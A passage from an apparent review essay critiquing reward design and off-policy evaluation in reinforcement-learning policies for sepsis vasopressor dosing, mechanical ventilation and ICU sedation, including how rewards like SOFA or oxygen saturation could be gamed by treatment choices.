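The modified policy kept only about a quarter of the learned policy's estimated advantage over the doctors (0.91 of 3.74). Smoother dosing may lose some real benefit, but it seems more likely that much of the advantage was never real, as may also be true of Yan and colleagues' estimates. The records contain so few abrupt dose changes that a model fitted to them can hardly measure the harm such changes do.

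### A score that falls when the drug stops

A separate weakness of the SOFA part of the reward is that treatment changes the score directly. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the original scoring table, in which a patient on noradrenaline gets 3 circulation points for a dose up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 for any higher dose. A patient on no vasoactive drug gets 1 point if the MAP is below 70 mm Hg, however far below.

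A hypothetical patient with a MAP of 66 on 0.15 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline scores 4. If the drug is stopped and the MAP falls to 52, the patient scores 1. Provided the other organs' points stay the same, the total has fallen by 3 while the patient has gone further into shock. Starting the drug raises the score. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that even a very low dose of noradrenaline brings 3 points, so a patient whose pressure recovers on it can look worse.

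The score uses dose because the dose a patient needs is normally a good sign of how badly the circulation is failing, as long as doctors treat everyone to a similar blood pressure. Lambden and colleagues accept that pressure targets can confound the circulation points, but expect comparisons within a trial to remain fair if both groups have the same target. A learned policy has no such target, and it sets the dose used to calculate the score.

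#### How large the incentive is

Under Raghu's reward, the 3-point fall earns 0.375. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so, ignoring discounting and lactate, this gain would offset a 1.25-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. A lactate rise of only 0.2 mmol/L would cancel the gain, so the lactate term is a useful safeguard if someone measures lactate soon enough.

The incentive is stronger in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which subtracts 1 from the reward for each SOFA point gained and a further 0.1 per window for each point of the current score. Its final reward is ±25. The same 3-point fall in SOFA now adds 3 to the reward, enough to offset a 6-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. The lactate penalty is still capped at 2, so it can't cancel this within one window.

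Scoring severity over a longer time window can weaken the incentive to stop a drug abruptly. The standard SOFA score uses the worst value from the past 24 hours, so stopping a drug lowers it only after a delay. A score calculated only from the data in each 4-hour window falls much sooner.

The effect of this reward also depends on which dose is paired with each state. If both come from the same window, the SOFA score at the start of a step already includes that window's dose. When a doctor stops the drug in the next window, the algorithm credits the resulting fall in SOFA to the previous dose. It credits the fall to the decision to stop only if each state is paired with the next window's dose. Correcting the timing error described earlier could therefore expose this flaw in the reward.

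All this follows from the definition of the score, but none of the studies discussed here documents a policy that learned to stop vasopressors to lower SOFA. Jia's policy, trained on this kind of reward, gave vasopressors more than twice as often as the doctors. Raghu's policy did undertreat patients with SOFA scores above 15, but Gottesman and colleagues saw the same tendency with a reward based only on survival. A direct test would be to train the same algorithm twice, with and without the drug-based points, and compare the doses.

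SOFA's dependence on treatment also weakens one of Jia and colleagues' reassurances. They found that SOFA was the most important variable in predicting whether the doctors or the modified policy would give a vasopressor, and took this as a sign of sensible decisions. They had removed the current vasopressor dose from the predictors, but SOFA is calculated partly from that dose.

#### The 2025 revision

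*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the SOFA score using data from 3.3 million intensive-care patients. SOFA-2 still counts vasopressor doses, but with higher thresholds. A combined noradrenaline and adrenaline dose scores 2 points up to 0.2 µg/kg/min, 3 points up to 0.4 and 4 points above that, with extra rules for other drugs.

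| Invented patient | Original SOFA circulation points | SOFA-2 circulation points |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 66 on noradrenaline at 0.15 | 4 | 2 |
| MAP 66 on noradrenaline at 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| MAP 52 after the drug is stopped | 1 | 1 |

Stopping a low dose now lowers the score by 1 instead of 3, but stopping a high dose still lowers it by 3.

When vasopressors are unavailable or ruled out by a limit on treatment, SOFA-2 scores pressure alone: 1 point for a MAP of 60–69, 2 for 50–59, 3 for 40–49 and 4 below 40. A reward designer could reduce the problem by using these cut-offs for every patient not on vasopressors. The patient with a MAP of 52 would then score 2 without the drug, so stopping the low dose would bring no gain. Stopping a high dose at that pressure would still lower the score from 4 to 2.

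### Early signals or survival alone

There is a way to give early rewards without changing which policy is best. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, explain the method, called potential-based reward shaping. Designers assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for healthier patients. At each step they add

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Over a whole stay, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state is fixed, so if the potential at the very end is set to zero, no choice of doses can change the total.

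This would also neutralise the SOFA incentive. If the potential is −0.125 times the SOFA score and there is no discounting, stopping the drug still adds 0.375 to the immediate reward. But the reward at the last step, where the potential returns to zero, is then 0.375 lower, an offset that Raghu's reward lacks.

The lactate term departs further from this form, because tanh makes one large change count for less than several small ones with the same total. If lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one window, the penalty is almost exactly 2. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four windows, the rewards add up to 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the patient has a net gain of about 4, while a patient whose lactate never changed gains nothing from this term.

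Xu and colleagues keep the potential but drop the final reward for survival, so the guarantee no longer applies. Their reward depends on how normal the patient's readings are, minus a penalty for treatment. A language model chooses the readings and writes the reward code, and older readings count for less. This avoids the cruder approach of giving a point whenever blood pressure is between 70 and 80, which they warn would encourage any action that raises pressure directly.

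They choose among candidate rewards partly by how well each tracks a combination of survival and stable SOFA scores, so vasopressor doses can still influence the choice. On three treatment tasks, they report importance-sampling scores 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians'. These estimates have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones and don't show that the new rewards would save more lives.

*TECM* (2025) replaces SOFA's steps with smooth curves, because SOFA scores a platelet count of 102 the same as 149 but better than 99. Smoothing removes these jumps, but the score can still count treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed SOFA reward with an extra penalty for vasopressor use, and tracks lactate separately as a safety measure. The penalty discourages needless use of the drug, but if the smoothed score also counts the dose, giving it to a patient who needs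 it lowers the reward twice. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) keeps changes in SOFA and lactate as additional objectives alongside 90-day survival.

#### The case for survival

A reward based only on survival avoids these loopholes because changing how a score is calculated cannot improve it. Riachi and colleagues consider it simpler and less prone to misspecification. Like the AI Clinician team, Yu and Huang worry that better short-term readings need not mean better survival (*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, 2023).

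Clinical trials give this concern some support. The European Medicines Agency accepts a change in SOFA as a measure of benefit in exploratory sepsis trials. But Lambden and colleagues describe a vitamin C trial in which fewer treated patients died, with no apparent difference in the change in SOFA. The SOFA comparison left out patients who had died, which may have hidden a benefit. A reward that adds a penalty for death avoids that particular error, but the trial shows how far changes in SOFA and mortality can diverge.

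Researchers who reward survival have to decide when to measure it. Jia and colleagues switched from hospital deaths to deaths within 90 days, because some patients who are unlikely to survive choose to go home, and a hospital-based reward would count them as successes. Xu and colleagues used survival to discharge from intensive care in their survival-only comparison. They argue that a death 60 days after discharge is outside the policy's control and could make good early treatment look bad. Measuring deaths over a longer period adds noise, but stopping at discharge can reward moving a dying patient elsewhere, which seems the more serious fault.

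#### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

A survival reward leaves out the quality of recovery. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture it using doctors' discharge summaries. A language model rated each patient's course from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Tan and colleagues then trained a reward function to give a higher total reward to stays with better ratings.

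They compared it with three other rewards on MIMIC-IV. One of these used NEWS2, a warning score based on vital signs. The table shows how each reward's total over a stay correlated with what happened to the patient:

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support | Time to recovery from shock | Average vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
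| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2 and survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The reward with SOFA and lactate added tracked these measures of recovery no better than survival alone. It also correlated only weakly with vasopressor dose, so there is no sign that the SOFA term strongly penalised the drug, although a correlation over whole stays could miss an effect on individual decisions.

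Tan and colleagues next trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm. They measured how far the doctors' doses had differed from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the difference was larger. The link with hospital deaths was almost the same for the policies based on summaries, survival, and SOFA with lactate. The policy based on summaries had the strongest links with recovery and lower drug use.

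The method itself partly produces the result for drug use, because if a policy recommends little treatment, patients who received a lot will differ from it most, whether or not its advice is good. Days free of organ support have a similar problem, because stopping a vasopressor early can add to them. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but say their results show associations, not causes.

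Confounding may also have affected the learned reward. The reward takes the dose as an input, and among patients with SOFA scores below 5 it was consistently lower for higher doses. Some of those doses may have been unnecessary, but doctors also give more drugs to patients who are deteriorating in ways the score misses. A reward trained on those patients' summaries could therefore penalise higher doses because of the illness that prompted them.

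## Ventilation policies and what their rewards left out

Designers of ventilation policies also have to choose between rewarding survival and rewarding short-term readings, and some settings that quickly improve a reading can injure the lungs. In invasive ventilation, a machine pushes air through a tube in the patient's windpipe. Inserting the tube is intubation, and removing it is extubation. Most of the policies below choose some or all of three settings:

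- Tidal volume is the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight.
- Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out. It keeps the air sacs from collapsing, but too much can reduce the heart's output.
- The oxygen fraction is the share of oxygen in the gas, which is 21% in ordinary air. High levels are toxic.

### When intubation is the only available treatment

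The simplest ventilation policy decides only whether to intubate. Gottesman and colleagues computed one for sepsis patients, and it overused intubation until it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

Invented numbers show how a missing action can produce this behaviour. Suppose 200 patients share a state. Intubation makes no difference to their survival, while a vasopressor cuts mortality from 50% to 30%. Doctors tend to give both treatments to the same people:

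| | Intubated | Deaths | Not intubated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| No vasopressor | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 46 (46%) |

An algorithm that can choose only whether to intubate uses the bottom row. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, intubation has a value of 32 and no intubation has a value of 8, so the policy intubates everyone. If doctors kept giving vasopressors to the same 100 patients, mortality would stay at 40%, and 100 more people would be intubated for no benefit. If the algorithm can also choose whether to give vasopressors, it compares patients within each row, and the advantage of intubation disappears.

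The confounder in this example is another treatment, which the records contain but the designers left out. This mechanism would explain why adding actions removed the behaviour, but Gottesman and colleagues didn't test it separately or report the size of the excess. Policies for ventilator settings have the same weakness, because they can attribute to a setting the effect of a muscle relaxant or a change in sedation that doctors ordered at the same time.

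### VentAI and a reward for survival

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021), Peine, Hallawa and colleagues applied a method much like the AI Clinician's to three ventilator settings. They built their system, VentAI, from 11,943 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III and also tested it on 25,086 from eICU, a database of American intensive-care units. They sorted 4-hour windows into 650 clusters and divided each setting into seven ranges, which gave 343 combinations. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no term for lung injury.

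In their abstract, Peine and colleagues report an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI on MIMIC-III, compared with 51.1 for the clinicians. In the main text, they report 91.98 for the best policy on the test patients. Without discounting, a return of 92 would mean a mortality of 4%, but actual 90-day mortality was 15.8%. The clinicians' 51.1 is also an estimate from the learned model. When Peine and colleagues compared VentAI with what they call observable clinician behaviour, its lead on the test patients fell from 40.9 points to 20.9.

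The comparison is arguably fairer for ventilation than for sepsis, because a ventilated patient always has some ventilator setting, so no policy can score well by giving no treatment. But the estimate of a policy's performance still depends on the few patients whose settings matched the policy throughout.

The table shows how VentAI's choices differed from the clinicians' over 36,225 decisions:

| Setting | Change in number of choices | Relative change |
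|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume 2.5–5 mL/kg | +2,406 | +5,119% |
| Tidal volume 5–7.5 mL/kg | +12,504 | +203% |
| Tidal volume 7.5–10 mL/kg | −11,415 | −51% |
| PEEP up to 5 cmH₂O | −4,399 | −27% |
| PEEP 5–7 cmH₂O | +4,049 | +29% |
| Oxygen 50–55% | +2,602 | +140% |
| Oxygen above 55% | −1,353 | −60% |

The large shift to 5–7.5 mL/kg agrees with clinical guidelines, which suggest starting at 6 mL/kg in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammatory lung injury, and staying below 8 mL/kg in other patients. This agreement is encouraging because the algorithm was rewarded only for survival. But the data run from 2001 to 2012, when smaller breaths were becoming standard and other care was probably improving too, so the algorithm may have attributed some of the benefit of that other care to the smaller breaths.

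VentAI's choices in the first row are harder to defend. The row's two figures imply that clinicians chose a volume of 2.5–5 mL/kg about 47 times and VentAI about 2,450 times. Some patients may benefit from such small breaths, but 47 choices spread over hundreds of clusters are too few to identify them. At 4 mL/kg, a patient also needs twice as many breaths a minute as at 8 mL/kg to move the same amount of air, and the main version of VentAI doesn't set the breathing rate.

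VentAI also chose more than 50% oxygen about 30% more often than the clinicians did (last two rows combined). Peine and colleagues emphasise that it avoided oxygen above 55%, but most of its added choices were just below that level.

Two example patients show how optimistic the estimates can be. One was a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease, and the other was an 82-year-old man in a cardiac surgery unit. Both died within 90 days, so each had a reward of −100. Under VentAI's settings, their estimated rewards were +96 and +98, which would mean near-certain survival.

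VentAI also changed the settings more often than the clinicians did, 25 times compared with 5 for the older man. Peine and colleagues present this as individualised care and cite an animal study in which varying the breaths affected lung function. However, a policy based on clusters can change its recommendation whenever a patient crosses into a neighbouring cluster, so frequent changes are weak evidence that the policy is responding to the patient's needs.

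Later researchers objected to both the states and the reward. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, argue that clustering can introduce bias and lose important detail. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, object that mortality depends heavily on the underlying disease and is a poor measure of ventilation. Peine and colleagues themselves suggest that a reward for avoiding lung injury might tie the settings more directly to the outcome. They also expect VentAI's advantage to be smaller on recent data, because doctors now follow the guidelines more closely.

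### Tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) presented DeepVent, which they designed to avoid choosing settings with little support in the data. They trained it on MIMIC-III with conservative Q-learning and compared it with a network trained by double deep Q-learning, a common method that doesn't penalise rarely used actions.

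The comparison network often recommended tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, about twice what guidelines allow, and PEEP of up to 15 cmH₂O. Doctors rarely used either setting. The network's value estimates averaged above 1, the highest possible return. DeepVent mostly chose 5–7.5 mL/kg and PEEP of up to 5 cmH₂O, and scored 0.743 on fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 0.502 for the physicians. The dangerous volumes probably came from overestimated values, since DeepVent's conservative learning largely removed them.

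DeepVent's reward was +1 if the patient survived to 90 days and −1 if the patient died, plus a smaller term for changes in APACHE II, a severity score on which higher is worse. Kondrup and colleagues removed the oxygen fraction and breathing rate from the score so that the policy couldn't increase its reward just by choosing normal-looking settings. The SOFA-based rewards for sepsis lacked this sensible precaution.

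As printed, the reward formula subtracts the old APACHE score from the new one, which would reward deterioration. This may be a misprint, because the text describes a reward for improvement. The discount factor of 0.75 per 4-hour step is also puzzling. A 72-hour record has 18 steps, and $0.75^{17}\approx 0.0075$, so at the first step the difference between survival and death is worth only 0.015. A small change in APACHE could easily outweigh that. The physicians' score of 0.502 couldn't arise with so steep a discount over stays of this length, so the evaluation presumably used a factor closer to 1.

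#### Simulated lungs

Four years later, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested DeepVent's method on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients whose hearts and lungs respond to the settings. They counted how often a policy kept oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood at acceptable levels without exceeding a peak airway pressure of 35 cmH₂O:

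| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent's method | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| New method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent's method far outscored the clinicians on past records, but in simulation it met the limits less often than they did. The two columns measure survival and short-term safety, so a policy could do better on one and worse on the other. The percentages correspond to 43 simulated patients for the clinicians, 34 for DeepVent's method and 47 for the new one. The new method's lead of four patients over the clinicians is weak support for it, particularly as some of its developers also built the simulator.

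The new method was trained on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Its reward combines survival, APACHE II and driving pressure, the extra pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. Lower driving pressure reduces the risk of injury, but these patients were on pressure-controlled ventilation, in which the policy chooses the inflating pressure itself. The policy could therefore earn reward by lowering the pressure even if the breaths became too small to clear carbon dioxide. Yu and colleagues report no sign of this. In the simulation, they assessed driving pressure only in twins whose blood gases were acceptable, and it fell in nearly all of them.

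### Raising the oxygen reading

Rewarding blood oxygen creates a more direct temptation, because turning up the oxygen fraction can raise the reading within minutes. Lee and colleagues tested the effect on 10,739 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III. Their reward at each 4-hour step was the gain in oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, but only if saturation was below 95% both before and after. They subtracted a penalty for tidal volumes of at least 10 mL/kg and another for an oxygen fraction of at least 60%. They also trained policies without the penalties, then simulated all of them with a model based on similar patients:

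| Policy | Steps with at least 60% oxygen, no penalties | Steps with at least 60% oxygen, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 3 levels | 60.9% | 0% |
| Decision tree, 5 levels | 99.3% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| Model that copies clinicians | 25.6% | – |

Without penalties, the larger tree gave nearly everyone high oxygen nearly all the time. It also had the best result on saturation, with every simulated stay ending at 95% or above. About 87% of patients had started above 95%, where more oxygen added no reward but also brought no penalty, so the algorithm had no incentive to lower it. This is the clearest observed case of a ventilation policy raising its reward in a way that could harm the lungs, although the simulation did not model that harm.

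The penalties caused the opposite problem in the trees, which never used high oxygen, even for patients who might need it. With the larger tree, saturation fell by an average of 1.9 points in the few stays that ended below 95%. That average is weak evidence because it probably comes from about six simulated stays. The neural network did better because it could reserve high oxygen for some patients.

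The formula also ignores some falls in oxygen saturation, and the penalties don't correct this. A fall from 97% to 88% loses no points because the patient started above the 95% limit. A rise from 88% to 94% then earns 6 points, though the final step from 94% to 96% earns none. A patient who stays at 97% earns nothing, so the reward favours the patient who deteriorated and partly recovered. In principle, a policy could score well by letting saturation drop and raising it again. Lee and colleagues' simulations show no sign of this, since at least 98% of stays ended at 95% or above under every policy. Researchers still use the formula. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept it unchanged and added information from doctors' notes to the state, which can't make the reward count the falls it ignores.

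*Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics* (2024) uses a smoother reward. It gives points for readings within a healthy range, subtracts more the further they fall outside it, and penalises settings in proportion to their size. A policy therefore can't avoid the whole penalty by choosing 59% oxygen instead of 60%.

#### Low PEEP and large breaths

In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe EZ-Vent, a policy rewarded for survival to hospital discharge, oxygen saturation between 94% and 98%, and mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mm Hg. They trained it by batch-constrained learning on 21,595 patients from eICU and tested it on 5,105 from MIMIC-IV. Its estimated mortality in MIMIC-IV was 29.1%, compared with 30.6% under the physicians, and the estimated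 share of time in the oxygen range rose from 40.5% to 49.0%.

The policy chose low PEEP and high tidal volumes more often than the physicians did at every level of SOFA score. Clinicians usually protect injured lungs with the opposite settings, low tidal volumes and higher PEEP. Liu and colleagues reply that this protective strategy may not suit every ventilated patient. They could be right, since many of their patients may not have had ARDS, but at least two other explanations are less favourable.

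The policy's preference for low PEEP and large breaths may come from its reward. High PEEP can lower blood pressure, so low PEEP may help keep it in the rewarded range, while larger breaths may keep up the oxygen level. The reward doesn't penalise either choice for stretching the lungs. The preference may also come from confounding, because doctors tend to use high PEEP and small breaths for patients with the worst lungs, who die more often. Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Retraining the policy with a penalty for large breaths would show how much its preference for them depends on the reward.

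Their estimates are also weak evidence that the policy's settings are better. In the eICU data, a policy that picked settings at random had an estimated mortality of 15.2%, only slightly above the physicians' 14.3%. It even appeared to keep patients in the oxygen and blood-pressure ranges for longer than the physicians did. Missing data may be part of the problem. Two thirds of the eICU patients had gaps in their data, and for half of those patients, the team filled in at least 87% of the values. When no earlier value existed, the team used the next one, so the state can include a measurement taken later.

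#### Changing the weights and limiting the steps

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) addressed the difficulty of balancing short-term readings against long-term outcomes. It used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from Dutch hospitals, and its policies could choose only PEEP and the oxygen fraction, or no ventilation. The short-term reward depended on oxygenation and on how much of each breath did not exchange gas. The final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge.

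The team trained 69,120 models with six different balances between the short-term and final rewards. Of the 17,182 policies that scored well at first, 44% did poorly when the team rescored them with other balances. Rescoring is a useful test for policies that depend on one arbitrary choice of weights, but it can't reveal a goal missing from the reward, because all six versions contain the same terms.

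Roggeveen and colleagues measured oxygenation by the PaO₂/FiO₂ ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. The policy sets that fraction. Suppose a patient has an oxygen pressure of 80 mm Hg on 80% oxygen, a ratio of 100. If the policy lowers the oxygen to 50% and the pressure falls to 55 mm Hg, the ratio rises to 110 although the blood carries less oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues don't report a policy that did this, and their exact formula may limit how much a policy could gain this way.

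Roggeveen and colleagues also restricted each recommendation to settings adjacent to the current one. Unlike the penalty that Jia and colleagues used for vasopressors, this rule makes abrupt changes between ventilator settings impossible. But if a patient suddenly deteriorates, the policy, which makes hourly decisions, would need three hours to go from the lowest oxygen range to the highest. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude the best action. One high-scoring model also had a marked bias against PEEP of 10–14 cmH₂O with 80–100% oxygen. The sickest patients often need these settings, so confounding is a likely cause. Roggeveen and colleagues thought the bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

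### Rewarding time off the ventilator

Yousuf and colleagues wanted a reward that reflects the quality of ventilation better than survival does. They chose ventilator-free days, a common outcome in clinical trials. A patient who comes off the ventilator after 5 days and stays off has 23 ventilator-free days out of 28. Their IntelliLung data cover 12,572 patients from American and European databases and are divided into 1-hour steps. Their policies choose six ventilator settings.

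The reward also gives up to 1 point per hour for keeping seven readings in safe ranges. On its own, this would favour keeping a stable patient on the ventilator to collect more points, so the reward subtracts 1 point every hour. Three measures of oxygen make up half the weight of the safe-range score, which leaves out airway pressure and tidal volume. The reward therefore reflects lung injury only indirectly, through abnormal readings or more days on the ventilator.

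The target ranges are a matter of judgement. An oxygen saturation of 90% earns the full reward for that measure under IntelliLung but a penalty under EZ-Vent, while 97% is within EZ-Vent's range but above IntelliLung's.

Yousuf and colleagues add the ventilator-free days, as a share of the maximum, to the reward at every hour on the ventilator. They argue that this can't encourage long episodes because the share falls to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum. But the total can rise for a long time before it falls. Take a patient whose readings are always in range, so that the hourly point and the hourly penalty cancel out. Ignoring discounting, $d$ days of ventilation earn a total proportional to

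$$24d\left(1-\frac{d}{28}\right)$$

For this ideal patient, the total reward before discounting is about 45 for 2 days on the ventilator and peaks at about 168 for 14 days. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the peak comes at about a week. Either way, the reward favours keeping the patient on the ventilator for longer than 2 days.

Their results suggest that this doesn't usually happen. The clinicians' estimated return was −8.83, so the average hour on the ventilator lost points, and the learned values were lower for longer episodes (a correlation of −0.33). The incentive could still affect very stable patients, who may be closest to extubation.

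Of the three main policies, the one with the highest estimated return (−3.02) departed furthest from the recorded combinations of patient condition and ventilator settings. The researchers preferred a policy that scored −6.90 but stayed much closer to the data.

#### Coming off too early

A reward for early extubation could also lead a policy to extubate patients too soon, and they may then need reintubation. In the EZ-Vent study, 16.7% of the eICU patients and 30.7% of the MIMIC-IV patients were reintubated. IntelliLung's reward discourages this by counting days off the ventilator only until reintubation. A patient who comes off on day 5 and goes back on at day 7 gets 2 days, while one who comes off for good on day 10 gets 18.

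Its treatment of death is less careful. Many trials give zero ventilator-free days to anyone who dies within the 28 days. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between extubation and death, to distinguish patients who die after extubation from those who die on the ventilator. A patient extubated on day 3 who dies on day 20 gets 17 days, one more than a patient who needs the ventilator until day 12 and survives.

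IntelliLung's policies can't remove the tube, so they could exploit this only through the ventilator settings. The more likely error is again confounding. Doctors lower PEEP and oxygen as patients recover, so low settings often come shortly before extubation, and an algorithm could wrongly attribute the recovery to the settings. Roggeveen and colleagues' policies can recommend stopping ventilation, and their reward takes length of stay into account, but they can recommend stopping only from certain settings. Neither study documents a policy that learned to extubate too early. Weaning policies, which often choose sedation as well, make the extubation decision more directly.

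## Sedation policies and the readings that sedatives change

Weaning a patient from the ventilator also means reducing the sedatives that make the breathing tube bearable. Staff judge the dose largely by how the patient behaves. The Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), for example, runs from −5 for a patient who can't be roused to +4 for a combative one, with 0 for one who is calm and alert.

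Such readings are risky to use as a reward because a sedative changes them directly, much as a vasopressor dose changes the SOFA score. An agitated patient may be in pain, short of oxygen or delirious. Enough sedative will quiet the patient in each case, whether or not anyone has treated the cause.

*Nociception level index variations in ICU* included deeply sedated patients who were also on muscle relaxants. During painful stimulation, their score on a behavioural pain scale stayed at 3, its minimum, while an index of the body's reaction to pain rose from an average of 9.3 to 32.6. The scale isn't meant for paralysed patients, but an algorithm that read these scores from a database would treat the patients as free of pain.

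The evidence that learned policies exploit sedatives' effects on readings is much weaker than the evidence on sepsis. For sepsis, outside researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician and read the notes of patients it would have treated. Most of the known problems with sedation policies were identified from the developers' own caveats or by working through their reward formulas. A formula can show what a policy could gain, but not what it learned to do.

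### Stable vital signs as the goal

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) used 2,464 admissions from MIMIC-III. Every 10 minutes, its policy chose whether to ventilate the patient and which of four levels of sedation to give. The reward favoured steady vital signs within range and successful extubation. It penalised reintubation, failed breathing trials and time on the ventilator. It had no term for pain, depth of sedation or the amount of drug given.

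Sedation can help keep vital signs steady, and the reward penalises any change of more than 20% between readings. If a patient's heart rate rises from 80 to 104 between readings as the sedative wears off, this 30% rise incurs a penalty that continued sedation would have avoided. The terms for ventilator time and extubation discourage heavy sedation, since it makes a patient hard to wean. The net effect depends on how the terms are weighted, and Prasad and colleagues reported that their results were very sensitive to the weights.

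The team's better policy matched the doctors' sedation level 58% of the time. A neural-network version managed 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Patients whose treatment differed more from the better policy tended to have more reintubations, but this may be because difficult patients need more unusual treatment. The team also excluded everyone who was not successfully discharged, so the data contain no deaths that could teach a policy which doses are dangerous.

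Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, kept the same reward terms but tried to infer their weights from doctors' decisions. They used 707 admissions in which patients received propofol, a common sedative. The largest inferred weights were for ventilator time (0.28) and vital signs within range (0.26). Yu, Liu and Zhao concluded that doctors put physiological stability ahead of oxygen criteria.

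This conclusion is weak, because a policy with all seven weights equal matched the doctors' sedation almost as often as one with the inferred weights (53.9% against 54.2%). Very different rewards can therefore fit the same decisions about equally well. The text also describes the term with the largest weight as a penalty for time on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds points for that time, and the weights could not be negative. Unless the formula is misprinted, the reward favours keeping patients ventilated.

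The policy matched the doctors' ventilation decisions 99.7% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the setting rarely changes. A patient who comes off the ventilator after three days has 432 ten-minute steps and one change. Repeating the current setting would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss the only decision that matters, which is when to take the patient off the ventilator. The policy's 13 input readings also include no measure of sedation, so its choice of propofol level can't take into account whether the patient is awake.

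*Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020), a follow-up study, added a penalty for departing from the doctors' doses. The penalty left the share of matching sedative doses at 41.5% but reduced the average error. According to the abstract, staying closer to the doctors "improves the therapeutic effect", but the study measured only agreement with them. If doctors tend to oversedate, a policy that copies them more closely will tend to oversedate too.

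In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez later looked for rewards whose policies stay reasonably close to past performance and can be evaluated with confidence. These criteria should rule out some strange policies, but a reward that favours habitual oversedation could still meet them.

### Sedation scores and blood pressure

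In *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021) trained a policy to set hourly doses of propofol and the opioid fentanyl, using data from 1,757 MIMIC-IV patients, all of whom survived. The policy earned reward for keeping depth of sedation at 3 to 4 on the Riker Sedation-Agitation Scale (SAS), on which 1 means unarousable, 4 calm and 7 dangerously agitated. It also earned reward for keeping mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 to 85 mm Hg, and lost reward for higher doses.

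| | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time outside the sedation range | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Time outside the pressure range | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Average SAS score (standard deviation) | 3.42 (0.07) | 3.47 (1.04) |
| Average propofol dose | 10.5 | 24.2 |

The doctors' column contains recorded scores, but the policy's results depend on a neural network's predictions of how patients would respond, and those predictions hardly vary. A model that ignored the drugs and predicted a score of 3.47 for everyone would show every patient in the sedation range all the time. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from comparing nearly constant predictions with real patients' scores, which are sometimes 2 or 5.

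The model also predicts slightly deeper sedation with less than half the propofol and about the same amount of fentanyl. Eghbali and colleagues attribute the lower SAS scores to the lower doses, but lower scores mean deeper sedation, as they note elsewhere, so lower doses should raise the scores. If the difference is more than noise, confounding is a more likely explanation. Doctors may give more propofol to agitated patients, so high doses and high scores occur together in the records.

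The sedation part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{SAS}}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{SAS}-3)}}-\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{SAS}-4)}}-1$$

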